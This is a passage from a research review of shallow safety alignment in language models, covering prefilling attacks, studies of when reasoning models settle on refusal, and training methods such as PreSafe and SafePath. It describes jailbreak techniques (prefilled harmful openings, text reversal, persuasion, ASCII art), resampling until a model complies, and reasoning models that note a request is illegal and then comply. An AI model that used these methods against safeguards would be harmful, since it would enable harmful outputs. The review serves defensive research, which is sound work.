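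The paper's main experiments don't test the proposed cause directly, because they measure KL divergence, counts of base-favored tokens and attack success rather than the size of the gradient at each position. In a useful intervention during text generation by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers lowered the logits of tokens that the base model favored more than the aligned model did. This cut the success rate of attacks with four-token prefills from 47.5% to 0.2%. Adding a similar penalty to training on harmful replies reduced the success of longer prefills on four models, for example from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

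### Theories of generation

Two other accounts describe how a reply unfolds but don't explain why training stays shallow. In *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025) treat a language model as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. They assume that a model which has refused never leaves the refusal state, and that each training step makes staying there more likely. They then calculate how many steps make the state nearly permanent. Most of the conclusion is already in the assumptions. In their example, the formula gives a probability of staying in refusal above 1, so they add a normalisation step.

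*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) offers a more general theory of critical windows, which are short stretches of generation that determine some feature of the output. For example, a few words might determine that a story is about a cat or that a reply is unsafe. Researchers can locate a window by resampling. The theory requires no assumption about how the model was trained, and a window can occur anywhere, not only at the opening of a reasoning trace. Li and colleagues argue that training on corrections from inside these windows lets a model recover, which supports Qi and colleagues' approach.

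### Where the explanations compete

| Account | Why later tokens learn little | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling argument | Training contains few bad openings | Adding bad openings improves recovery |
| Young's gradient analysis | Later tokens seldom change the expected harm | Proofs |
| Autoregressive consistency | The base model can already continue the text | Late tokens are more predictable, but far from certain |
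| Gradient concentration | The signal weakens with position | Late tokens change less; no direct test of the cause |

All four accounts support the same remedy, training on harmful partial replies, so its success can't show which of them is right. One result from the insertion experiment is more informative. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained to refuse after 50 harmful tokens, attacks with 50-token prefills succeeded 9.0% of the time, compared with 80.4% after training on plain refusals. The model evidently learned a good deal at around the fiftieth position, which counts against a training signal that fades with position alone. The result fits autoregressive consistency better, because a refusal is surprising at that point and surprising tokens have large gradients. It also fits the sampling argument, since the experiment supplied the missing examples.

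There is also evidence against part of Young's theory, from the intervention by Bach and colleagues. Young expects training on early tokens to alter later ones as a side effect, because all positions share weights, but predicts that this won't make recovery more likely. The intervention worked by exaggerating the difference between the aligned model and its base model, which should help only if that difference carries some information about safety. The evidence isn't conclusive, because four tokens is still very early in a reply and the intervention greatly changed the output distribution.

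*ShallowDefend* comes closer to a direct test. One version of its training rewards a model for choosing the right label, REFUSE or COMPLY, and otherwise checks only that a reply follows. The reward depends almost entirely on the label, so the reply should receive almost no useful training signal on average. The researchers then forced the label COMPLY in 104 harmful conversations. Every trained model still gave far more safe replies than its untrained counterpart, and the Llama model trained with this reward was about as safe as when it chose its own label.

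So training a model's decision can improve what it writes after a wrong decision, even without a reward for that improvement. Perhaps the weight changes that made the model quicker to recognise harm also affected the reply. But when the researchers forced REFUSE and then added the start of a harmful reply, the trained Llama model resisted short additions and became less resistant as they got longer. Training helped Qwen3-8B only slightly.

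### A two-quantity model of a reasoning trace

The following model is an illustration and doesn't come from any of these papers. Let $a$ be the probability that a reasoning trace responding to a harmful request has a sound opening, and $r$ the probability that the model recovers after a bad one, whether later in the trace or in the answer. Then

$$\text{harm in ordinary use}=(1-a)(1-r),\qquad\text{harm with a replaced opening}=1-r$$

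| | $a$ | $r$ | Harm in ordinary use | Harm with a replaced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.98 | 0.45 | 1.1% | 55% |
| Better openings | 0.999 | 0.45 | 0.055% | 55% |
| Better recovery | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.08% | 4% |
| Better openings, worse recovery | 0.999 | 0.10 | 0.09% | 90% |

The numbers are hypothetical, but the main recovery rates are plausible. The rate of 0.45 is close to the share of 40-token prefills that Llama-2-7B-Chat resisted, and 0.96 is close to the share of 25-token prefills that it resisted after training on harmful openings.

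Better openings and better recovery each reduce harm in ordinary use by more than a factor of ten, but only better recovery helps when an attacker replaces the opening. The last row is worrying because a developer who tested only ordinary requests would see harm fall from 1.1% to 0.09% and might not notice that the model had become much easier to attack.

In this model, better openings also reduce practice at recovering from bad ones. If 20% of openings are bad, 100,000 training rollouts (complete outputs that the language model writes during reinforcement learning) include 20,000 chances to practise recovery, compared with 100 if only 0.1% are bad. A developer can avoid this by supplying bad openings on purpose, since the amount of practice then no longer depends on $a$.

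The same model helps fill the gap in the sampling argument. Suppose training can adjust the log-odds of a sound opening and of recovery separately. A small increase in the first reduces ordinary harm at a rate of $a(1-a)(1-r)$, and a small increase in the second at a rate of $r(1-a)(1-r)$. The first rate is $a/r$ times the second. A base model that nearly always continues as it began might have $a=0.3$ and $r=0.02$, so training would push 15 times harder on the opening. Both rates also contain the factor $1-a$. By the time $a$ reaches 0.999, the push towards recovery is 700 times weaker than at the start if $r$ hasn't changed. So models may learn good openings first because of consistency, and then learn little recovery because bad openings have become rare.

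For simplicity, these calculations assume that every opening is either sound or bad and that a sound one never leads to harm, although the insertion attack shows that a model can go wrong after a good start. The first three rows of the table also treat $a$ and $r$ as independent. *ShallowDefend* gives some reason to think that training the early judgment can raise both, in which case the second row is too pessimistic.

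The most questionable assumption is that a model recovers equally often from its own mistakes and from an opening that someone else wrote. Its own mistakes may come mainly from disguised or ambiguous requests, which it could easily misjudge a second time. An imposed opening may follow an obviously harmful request, which makes the problem easier to notice, but an attacker can also choose the opening that is hardest to recover from. Checking the assumption requires bad openings that the model wrote itself, and with $a=0.999$, collecting 100 of them takes about 100,000 attempts.

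## Probing and resampling studies of when reasoning models decide

Reasoning models may make safety judgments early even without being trained to. Two 2026 studies of open-weight models tested this, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, concluded that the outcome is mostly determined near the start of the reasoning trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues concluded that the trace causally influences the outcome. Both studies included Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, so the choice of models can't fully explain the apparent conflict.

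### Predicting the outcome from the first token

Ri and colleagues also tested Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning. They avoided easy test sets such as AdvBench, where the four models complied at most 12% of the time. Their 2,500 harmful prompts consisted of 2,000 jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, and 500 expert-written prompts about threats to national security and public safety. For the probe, they added 6,750 harmless prompts, many of which look harmful. Each model answered each prompt once, and a final answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four safety classifiers labeled it as one.

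The probe used activations from the model's last layer at the first token of the trace. Ri and colleagues measured its performance mainly by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen compliance. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. The AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95, apparently with harmful and harmless prompts taken separately, and from 0.90 to 0.97 with the two pooled. For yes-or-no predictions, the probe's accuracy, averaged over refusals and compliances, was between 76% and 88%.

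A control classifier trained only on the text of that first token stayed close to chance, with a pooled AUROC of 0.50 to 0.60, so the token's text carries little information about the outcome. But the probe may still be detecting the kind of request rather than a decision. A classifier trained on the prompt's text would be a more demanding control, because it would show how much of the probe's success comes from the kind of request.

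Ri and colleagues also traced how well refusals and compliances separate at each point $t$ in the trace, using the ratio

$$J(t)=\frac{\lVert\mu_R(t)-\mu_C(t)\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W(t)}$$

The ratio divides the squared distance between the two groups' average activations by the total spread within the groups. It starts high, falls through the middle of the trace and rises again at the end. The same pattern appeared in five more models, including a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and two distilled models, which learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces.

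The valley might mean that the model becomes less certain while it reasons. It might also be partly an artifact of the measure. Nearly every trace starts with the same few words, but by the middle, one may discuss chemistry and another tax law. This variation would increase the spread within each group and lower the ratio, even if the information about refusal were still there.

### Cutting the trace short

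To see when the outcome settles, Ri and colleagues had each model write eight traces per prompt. They cut each trace at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length and sampled eight final answers from each cut. They measured disagreement among those answers as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share that are refusals. This is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly, and it would average 0.875 if a coin flip decided each answer. The actual average was already below 0.2 at the 20% cut and fell further after that.

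They conclude that reasoning is more like completing a beginning than revising it. The disagreement is strikingly low, but that doesn't quite establish their conclusion.

An average can hide a minority of undecided cases. For example, the average would be 0.2 if one in five truncated traces led to evenly split answers and the rest led to unanimous ones.

The coin flip is also a weak baseline. If a model always refuses a certain request, its answers will agree after 20% of the trace, but they would have agreed after 0% too. A better baseline is how much the answers disagree before the trace begins.

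The most serious problem is that the model seems to answer as soon as its reasoning is cut off, instead of finishing it. Suppose a model would comply in all eight answers if stopped at 20% of its reasoning, but would refuse in all eight if allowed to finish. Disagreement among the answers would be zero at both points, even though the remaining reasoning had reversed the outcome. Agreement at 20% therefore shows only that the text so far strongly determines an *immediate* answer. Showing that later reasoning rarely changes the outcome would require comparing the answers at 20% with those at 100% for each trace.

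### Thinking and no thinking

Ri and colleagues compared a full reasoning trace with no trace. They sampled 32 outputs per prompt in each condition and labeled the prompt by the majority. Depending on the model and the type of prompt, 70% to 97% of prompts got the same label in both conditions.

Where the label changed, thinking didn't consistently help. It made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning comply more often with both harmless and harmful prompts, while it made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more of both. No model improved on both types. A more lenient measure, which counted any shift in the refusal rate, gave largely the same results, with Phi-4-Reasoning a mild exception. Forcing the models to reason past their natural stopping point changed little.

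This is good evidence that thinking doesn't make these models much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but weaker evidence that thinking makes no difference. In the most affected case, thinking reversed the usual outcome for about 30% of prompts, which is a lot if the model had decided before it started thinking.

### Changes of stance within a trace

A reasoning trace can look deliberative, with the model leaning towards refusal in one sentence and towards compliance a few sentences later. Ri and colleagues tested whether such changes affect the final answer. They generated four traces for each of 500 prompts, half of them harmful. Three other language models labeled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Wherever the stance changed, the researchers cut the trace just before and just after the change, sampled 100 final answers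 from each cut and compared the refusal rates.

Only 15% to 34% of traces contained any change of stance. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of these changes had no statistically significant effect on the answer. Roughly three quarters happened when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. When a change did have a significant effect, it moved the answer in the direction the text suggested 87% to 98% of the time.

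| Model | Changes of stance per trace | Changes with a significant effect per trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 |

GPT-OSS-20B changes stance least often, but its changes are the most likely to matter.

Labeling errors probably inflate the share of stance changes that have no effect. The three labelers all agreed on only 64% of sentences, and a mislabeled sentence can make the stance seem to change when it didn't. The test also misses small effects. With 100 answers on each side, a rise in compliance from 0% to 3% wouldn't normally count as significant, though it would matter to an attacker who can try many times. Neither problem seems large enough to overturn the main finding that visible hesitation is a poor guide to whether the outcome is still undecided.

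The result is weaker evidence of when the outcome was settled. A change of stance near the end of a trace may have no effect because earlier reasoning had already settled the outcome, and that reasoning could have come at any point before the change.

### Fixing the trace

Yamaguchi and colleagues started with 1,946 prompts from five standard test sets, some clearly harmful and some borderline. For their first experiment, they added 500 more borderline prompts because GPT-OSS-20B refused so many of the original prompts. Each model generated five traces per prompt and five answers per trace. Answers should vary less within one trace than across all five if the trace affects the decision, and about equally if the model decides before the trace begins.

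The researchers measured variation by the standard deviation of the StrongREJECT scores, which run from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

| Model | Average score | Standard deviation, prompt fixed | Standard deviation, prompt and trace fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
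| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace roughly halved the variation in the two distilled DeepSeek models and nearly eliminated it in GPT-OSS-20B. This evidence is causal because the five traces were randomly sampled from the same prompt, so any systematic difference between their answers must come from the traces.

Some of the reduction is an artefact of sample size, however, because a standard deviation computed from five answers tends to be lower than one computed from 25. If 10% of a model's answers complied whichever trace it wrote, the average standard deviation within groups of five would still be about a third lower than across all 25. This could account for much of the drop in Qwen3-8B and some of the drop in the DeepSeek models, but it can't account for the 93% drop in GPT-OSS-20B.

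Individual prompts provide clearer evidence. One asked GPT-OSS-20B for a social media post arguing that surrogacy should be banned. Two of the model's five reasoning traces for this prompt led to compliance almost every time, and the other three led to refusal every time. The model's computation before the trace therefore hadn't settled whether it would comply.

### The first sentence

Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked for the point in the trace where the outcome settles. For each of two models, they sampled 32 prompts for which different traces led to different outcomes but repeated answers from the same trace agreed. They cut the traces after each sentence and had the model write the rest of the reasoning and the answer. This is a better test of whether later reasoning can change the outcome than asking for an answer immediately after the cut.

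In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the variation fell sharply within the first few sentences, often after the first. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell gradually over the whole trace.

The researchers also took first sentences that the distilled model had written itself and generated 15 continuations from each. Sentences with almost the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. For one request about identity theft, the average score was 0.07 or less after openings that described it as another person's request, but 0.87 and 0.98 after two openings that treated the task as the model's own problem. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models inherited these associations from DeepSeek-R1, though they didn't test DeepSeek-R1 itself.

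This is a rare measurement of how a model responds to its own bad openings rather than ones planted by an attacker. On this request, the distilled model hardly ever recovered. The rate can't be generalised, because the researchers picked prompts on which the trace decides the outcome. But it shows that a reasoning model can fail to correct a bad opening almost every time, even with an entire trace in which to reconsider.

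The difference between the two models is harder to interpret. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may teach a model the form of deliberation without its function. GPT-OSS-20B's training included reinforcement learning and deliberative alignment, while the developers of the distilled models document no safety-specific training. The researchers also acknowledge that the models differ in size.

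The two models also had different sets of 32 prompts. The published examples for the distilled model include plainly harmful requests, such as the one about identity theft. Those for GPT-OSS-20B are closer to borderline, such as the surrogacy post and a question about what might unintentionally trigger thoughts of self-harm. Borderline requests may take longer to judge. Running both models on the same prompts would help separate the effect of training from the effect of the request, although it may be hard to find enough prompts on which both are undecided.

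### How the two studies fit together

Separating differences among prompts from differences among traces for the same prompt resolves most of the apparent conflict. Before a trace begins, a model's activations depend only on the prompt, so they are identical for every trace it might write. A probe at that point cannot predict which traces will end in refusal. At best, it can estimate how often the prompt leads to refusal. The first token nearly always adds very little information.

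Such an estimate can still score very well. Suppose that 40% of prompts always end in refusal, 40% always end in compliance, and the other 20% end in either with equal probability, depending on the trace. A probe that output each prompt's exact refusal rate would have an AUROC of 0.98 and predict 90% of outcomes correctly, even though the trace would determine the outcome for one prompt in five. An AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95 is therefore compatible with the causal effects that Yamaguchi and colleagues found.

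Prompt selection explains much of the rest. The sentence-by-sentence experiment used only prompts with a standard deviation of at least 0.43. GPT-OSS-20B's average was 0.045, and standard deviations can't be negative, so at most about 10% of its prompts could have qualified. Suppose that after a fifth of the trace, the outcome was still equally likely to go either way for those 10% and had settled for all the others. In a similar mix of prompts, the disagreement measured by Ri and colleagues would average only about 0.09, well within their result. The average can therefore be low even if the outcome settles gradually on a small share of prompts.

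The two studies also agree about the distilled DeepSeek model more than their conclusions suggest. If the first sentence of the trace determines the outcome, then the trace causally affects the outcome, and the outcome is also settled early, since later text has very little effect.

The remaining disagreement is about emphasis and depends on which requests one cares about. For most prompts, the model's response is predictable before it starts reasoning, but for a minority it depends on the sampled reasoning trace and is sometimes settled by the first sentence. These uncertain prompts matter disproportionately for safety because an attacker can repeat a request until the model happens to write an opening that leads it to comply.

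Neither study shows that a model's activations at the start determine its decision. Yamaguchi and colleagues came closer to testing this by removing a "refusal direction", the difference between the average activations for refused and answered prompts. They computed it from the tokens just before the trace in one version and from the trace itself in another. Removing the direction increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than earlier researchers had found in chat models. It also typically reduced scores on ordinary reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Because they removed the direction at every token, the experiment shows that it affects refusal but not when.

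### Early signals in other decisions

Early predictability also appears in decisions unrelated to harm. Esakkiraja and colleagues used probes to predict whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call an outside tool on two sets of test questions. Just before the first token of the reasoning trace, the probes had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and test set, and above 0.95 in three. AUROC dipped about 5% of the way into the trace, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The probes' early predictions matched their predictions at the end of the trace more than 80% of the time.

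They also tested causation by steering the activations towards or away from a tool call. At the strongest setting, this flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test set and the direction of steering. Steering with a vector taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. After a flip, the trace often included a justification for the new decision. In one example, a user asked to hear a song, and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play music, but with steering, its reasoning led to setting the volume to 100.

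Reasoning made Qwen3-4B easier to steer. With thinking on, the strongest steering towards a tool call flipped 62% of decisions on one test set, compared with 29% with thinking off. This counts against the hope that a reasoning trace will naturally correct a bad initial inclination. However, the researchers derived the steering direction from activations before the trace and applied it throughout generation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could have recovered from steering applied only at the start.

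*Why2Speak* found nearly the opposite pattern in models that choose whether to act or abstain. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the trace, its probes had an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.68, about the same as the 0.63 for a text-only classifier. At the end of the trace, the AUROC rose to 0.976. The probes had to distinguish decisions within families of cases, which presumably removed many of the easy differences between prompts. Either reasoning models don't always decide early, or some probes can't detect it when they do.

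An earlier safety study, *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025), also found that predictions improve as the trace goes on. The study used models that other developers had fine-tuned on reasoning problems, with no further safety training afterwards. It used a probe to predict whether the final response to a harmful request would be safe. The probe was scored by F1, which combines the share of safe responses it found with the share of its "safe" predictions that were correct. A baseline that guessed at random in proportion to the training data scored 27.

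Predictions made far ahead, after at most five sentences of the trace, had an F1 of only about 35 to 40. After 30 to 40 sentences, F1 was 50 to 60, even when the model went on to write another 50 sentences. In a second set-up, F1 rose steadily from about 50 with none of the trace to between 75 and 80 with all of it. Chan and colleagues concluded that reliable prediction requires about half the trace.

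These scores aren't comparable with Ri and colleagues' results, although they look much less favourable to early decisions. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks cases, while F1 here depends heavily on finding the safe responses, which were a minority. Chan and colleagues also had far fewer prompts, and fine-tuning on maths may have weakened the association between recognising harm and refusing. They warn that their probes may have found a correlation rather than a cause.

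### Judgments lost near the end

Chan and colleagues also noticed cases where a model wrote in its reasoning that a request was illegal and that it shouldn't answer, then gave harmful instructions. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) looked for the point where the refusal disappears. They trained a probe on activations at the final token to distinguish refusals of AdvBench requests from ordinary answers to harmless questions, then applied it at every position as reasoning models worked through harmful requests.

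In models with poor safety results, the predicted probability of refusal rose during the trace and levelled off at about the same level as in well-aligned models, then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens, which close the trace and introduce the answer. Phi-4-Reasoning and a thinking version of Qwen3 did better on safety tests and showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often.

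On this account, a model can reach a sound judgment and lose it just before answering. But the probe may have learned to detect harmful subject matter rather than an intention to refuse, because its examples of refusal all came from harmful requests and its examples of normal answers all came from harmless ones. Its high scores during the reasoning trace would then show only that the model recognises the topic as harmful. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models can represent harmfulness and refusal separately, which makes this a real possibility.

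An intervention supports the idea that something specific happens at the end. Yin and colleagues ran each attention head's output at that point through the probe separately to find the heads that worked most strongly against refusal. Disabling 3% of the heads reduced the attack success rate to below 10%. They also fine-tuned two distilled models on just 700 examples, chosen because they showed the largest drop. On JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, attack success fell from 32.0% to 5.0% in one model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the other. These models seem to have needed relatively little new information to refuse. The main results include no over-refusal rate, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from refusing more requests of every kind.

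The drop may also help explain the valley that Ri and colleagues found. If activations in the middle of the trace mostly reflect that a request is harmful, they should look similar there whether the trace ends in refusal or compliance. The two groups would separate only at the end, when the refusal score falls in traces that end in compliance but stays high in the others. This can't be the whole explanation, because Phi-4-Reasoning shows the valley without much of a drop.

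### Longer reasoning and disguised requests

Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, tested whether reasoning itself makes models easier to attack. They gave models the 520 AdvBench requests, with reasoning on or off, either unaltered or disguised with one of three attack methods. FlipAttack reverses text, PAP adds persuasive arguments, and ArtPrompt hides words in ASCII art.

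| Request | Qwen3-8B, refusals without → with reasoning | GLM-4.6, refusals without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% → 99.8% | 100% → 99.7% |
| FlipAttack | 92.3% → 57.4% | 95.2% → 70.6% |
| PAP | 85.6% → 73.1% | 90.4% → 84.0% |
| ArtPrompt | 46.4% → 40.0% | 58.1% → 39.6% |

Reasoning barely changed refusals of plain requests but reduced refusals of disguised ones, sometimes by a lot. Ri and colleagues likewise found that thinking makes Qwen3-8B more compliant on a set of mostly disguised harmful prompts. The near-perfect results on plain requests may depend on the set-up. Wu and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose its most likely token, while Ri and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B complied with 12% of AdvBench requests under its usual sampling settings.

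The paper bases the term "alignment collapse" on its alignment loss rate, which is the percentage drop in accuracy on maths and logic problems after irrelevant text is added. This metric doesn't measure safety. For Qwen3-14B on competition maths problems, each wrapped in a family conversation, the rate rose from 9.2% without reasoning to 33.1% with the longest reasoning. This shows that reasoning can be sensitive to distraction, but only the refusal experiments show an effect on safety.

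They propose attention dilution as a cause. Attention weights at each step must add up to 1, so the tokens of a long trace can take attention away from the original request. They found that attention to the request falls as the trace grows. To counteract this, they repeated the request between the trace and the answer. On FlipAttack, Qwen3-8B's refusal rate rose from 57.4% to 64.6%, which recovers only about a fifth of the drop caused by reasoning. On ArtPrompt it rose from 40.0% to 47.1%, slightly above the rate without reasoning, and on PAP it barely changed. Dilution may explain some of the drop, but probably not most of it on FlipAttack.

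Another possible reason is that reasoning helps the model decode the disguise. A model that answers at once may not work out what a reversed request says, so it may refuse or fail to give a useful answer. With a trace, it can reconstruct the request and then comply. In that case, the model made its early judgment before decoding the request, so reasoning didn't erode a sound judgment. Giving the models harmless requests in the same disguises would help distinguish these explanations. If they refused those just as often without reasoning, the high refusal rates would be due more to the strange-looking text than to recognition of harm.

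## Training experiments that place the safety judgment early

Since 2025, researchers have trained models to make their safety judgment at several early points. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PreSafe, which tries to move the judgment ahead of the reasoning trace. *SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) trains only the first eight tokens of the trace. *SafeKey* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) targets the sentence that follows the model's restatement of the request. *ShallowDefend* places the judgment just before the reply.

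The recovery method RECAP trains on harmful openings, but none of these methods do, so any resistance they add to a replaced opening is a side effect. The table also includes direct-refusal training, which Jeung and colleagues used for comparison. It teaches a model to open its trace with "I should not answer this question!"

| Method | Where the training signal falls on harmful requests | What gets no direct training | Test with a replaced opening |
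|---|---|---|---|
| PreSafe | Activations on the request, and an immediate refusal | Reasoning about a harmful request | None reported |
| Direct refusal | A refusing sentence at the start of the trace | Reasoning after any other start | One compliant sentence in the trace |
| SafePath | The first eight tokens of the trace | The rest of the trace and the answer | One compliant sentence in the trace |
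| SafeKey | The whole output, with extra losses around one early sentence | Recovery from a harmful opening | 20 tokens of a harmful response |
| *ShallowDefend* | Assessment, decision and reply | The reply's content, if the reward checks only the label | Forced decisions, and harmful text after a forced refusal |

Most experiments use distilled DeepSeek models with 7, 8 or 14 billion parameters. Results are comparable only within a study. On StrongREJECT's harmful requests, the untrained 7B model scores 66.0% in PreSafe's main tests, 49.2% in SafePath's and 37.4% in SafeKey's, because the studies use different judges, scoring rules and samples.

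### Deciding before the trace

PreSafe began by comparing the same models with the reasoning trace switched on and off. In the table below, WildJailbreak is a set of disguised harmful requests and AIME 2024 is a maths competition.

| Model | StrongREJECT attack success, on → off | WildJailbreak attack success, on → off | AIME 2024 accuracy, on → off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 70.9% → 3.1% | 79.6% → 24.8% | 50.0% → 19.3% |
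| 8B | 32.3% → 3.6% | 71.1% → 27.0% | 40.0% → 14.0% |
| 14B | 53.7% → 0.5% | 66.8% → 14.5% | 56.7% → 21.1% |

These figures come from a different judge model than the 66.0% above. Switching the trace off removes most of the harmful compliance, but also cuts the models' success at competition maths by more than half. Jeung and colleagues found a similar safety gap when they closed the trace immediately, which cut the 7B model's StrongREJECT score from 49.2% to zero.

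Chen and colleagues conclude that safety degrades only when the trace is on. That fits these three models, but the effect may be smaller in others. In the four models that Ri and colleagues tested, thinking changed the usual outcome for at most about 30% of prompts. Chen and colleagues don't report how often their models refuse harmless requests with the trace off, so some of the apparent safety might be indiscriminate refusal.

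They also capped the length of the reasoning trace. On StrongREJECT, attack success fell fairly steadily as they lowered the cap from 1,024 tokens. On WildJailbreak, it stayed high even with caps as low as about 32 tokens, and dropped only when the cap left almost no reasoning. A few dozen tokens of reasoning are apparently enough to lead the models to comply with a disguised request.

PreSafe tries to keep the judgment a model makes without a trace and the abilities it has with one. It works as follows:

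1. A safer "teacher" responds to a set of requests, and the researchers record whether it refuses each one. In the main experiments, the teachers are the 7B model with its trace off and DeepSeek-V3, a much larger chat model.
2. The researchers train a classifier to predict these refusals from the request alone. The classifier uses BERT, a small language model from 2018, and gives each request $j$ a refusal probability $p'_j$.
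3. They average the reasoning model's last-layer activations over the tokens of the request. An auxiliary head, which is a single linear layer, turns this average into the model's own probability $p_j$.
4. They fine-tune the reasoning model and the head together on the combined loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[p'_j\log p_j+(1-p'_j)\log(1-p_j)\big]$$

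$M$ is the number of requests. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, which trains the model to give full reasoning and answers to harmless requests and to refuse harmful ones immediately. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is small when the head's output matches the classifier's. Its gradient passes through the head into the model, so training changes how the model represents the request before it writes anything. After training, the researchers discard the classifier and the head.

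On the 7B model, attack success fell from 66.0% to 5.4% on StrongREJECT and from 64.4% to 18.8% on WildJailbreak. Results were similar for the other five models, with final rates of 2.9% to 7.1% on StrongREJECT and 14.0% to 24.8% on WildJailbreak. Accuracy on maths and science problems changed little.

In the ablation without the head, which used only $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$, attack success on the 7B model was 11.2% on StrongREJECT but 53.6% on WildJailbreak. Learning to refuse immediately was therefore enough for most plain requests but did little for disguised ones. The requests were the same with and without the head, so the extra signal on the activations must have made the difference.

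PreSafe also raised the 7B model's refusals of harmless requests from 4.0% to 11.4%. These requests came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, so refusing one in nine would be a serious drawback. But the measure looks unreliable. By this measure, Qwen3-8B refused 11.8% of the requests before PreSafe training, whereas Ri and colleagues found that the same model refused only 6.0% of harmless prompts chosen to look harmful. The judge may be counting some poor answers as refusals. In both Qwen3 models, the measured rate fell slightly after training.

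Chen and colleagues report no prefilling test in the main text or appendix, though one would be useful. For harmful requests, the training examples contain a refusal and no reasoning. Both sample refusals in the paper begin with the sentence "I cannot comply with this request", much as Llama 2's refusals begin with stock phrases. If something makes the model start reasoning about a harmful request anyway, it has had no training from $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ on how to continue. WildJailbreak attack success also rose sharply at sampling temperatures above 0.8, which make unlikely openings more common. This could be because safety depends heavily on the opening, but a high temperature can also damage the rest of the output.

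The paper maps which weights changed most. They were mainly in the later layers, in components that transform each token's activations separately. However, the layers where weights changed are little evidence of how far into the output the effects extend.

### Eight tokens at the start of the trace

SafePath fine-tunes a model to begin its reasoning trace with "Let's think about safety first" when a request is harmful. The loss covers only those eight tokens, so everything after them, including whether the model refuses, depends on its existing abilities.

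The training requires little data and time. Jeung and colleagues trained the 7B model on 400 harmful prompts for about four minutes, and the 8B model on 40 harmful prompts and 40 maths problems for a minute and a half. Direct-refusal training took more than seven hours on either model. They also compared their method with SafeChain, which fine-tunes models on complete safe traces and answers.

For the prefilling attack, they started the trace with "Okay, let's provide clear instructions to assist the user." They used 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of questions that invite harmful answers. They had also tested BeaverTails prompts without the added sentence, and the two results are worth reading together:

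| Training | 7B, ordinary | 7B, prefilled | 8B, ordinary | 8B, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4% | 26.2% | 36.2% | 18.1% |
| Direct refusal | 32.1% | 32.2% | 16.5% | 25.7% |
| SafeChain | 39.3% | 22.9% | 34.0% | 15.9% |
| SafePath | 12.7% | 18.6% | 7.7% | 8.6% |

Models trained with SafePath produced the fewest harmful outputs after the prefill, while direct-refusal training made both models more vulnerable to the prefill than no training. In the 8B model, direct-refusal training cut harmful outputs on ordinary requests by more than half but increased them by about 40% after a prefill. This resembles the last case in the two-quantity model, where better openings come with worse recovery.

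The attack is oddly weak, though, since it made the untrained models less harmful. Perhaps the sentence pushes them towards bland, generic help, or the study used different scoring for the two tests. Either way, SafePath's low numbers don't show that it would withstand a harmful opening written for the particular request.

Jeung and colleagues also trained versions of the 8B model with firmer openings:

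| Opening that training teaches | Harmful outputs, BeaverTails | Accuracy, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 90.4% |
| "Let's think about safety first" | 7.7% | 84.0% |
| "I think it's a harmful request" | 2.7% | 47.6% |
| "I can't answer this question for safety reason[s]" | 2.0% | 75.8% |

The firmer openings prevented more harm, but the models also used them on harmless problems. In one example, the models refused a maths question about exchanging currency. SafePath's model also opened its trace on that question with a remark about safety, but then solved the problem. A misplaced opening that only raises the subject of safety can do little damage because the model has not yet judged the request, whereas if the opening states a verdict, the model has to reverse it. SafePath thus places a *reminder* early, and much of the safety judgment may still happen later in the trace.

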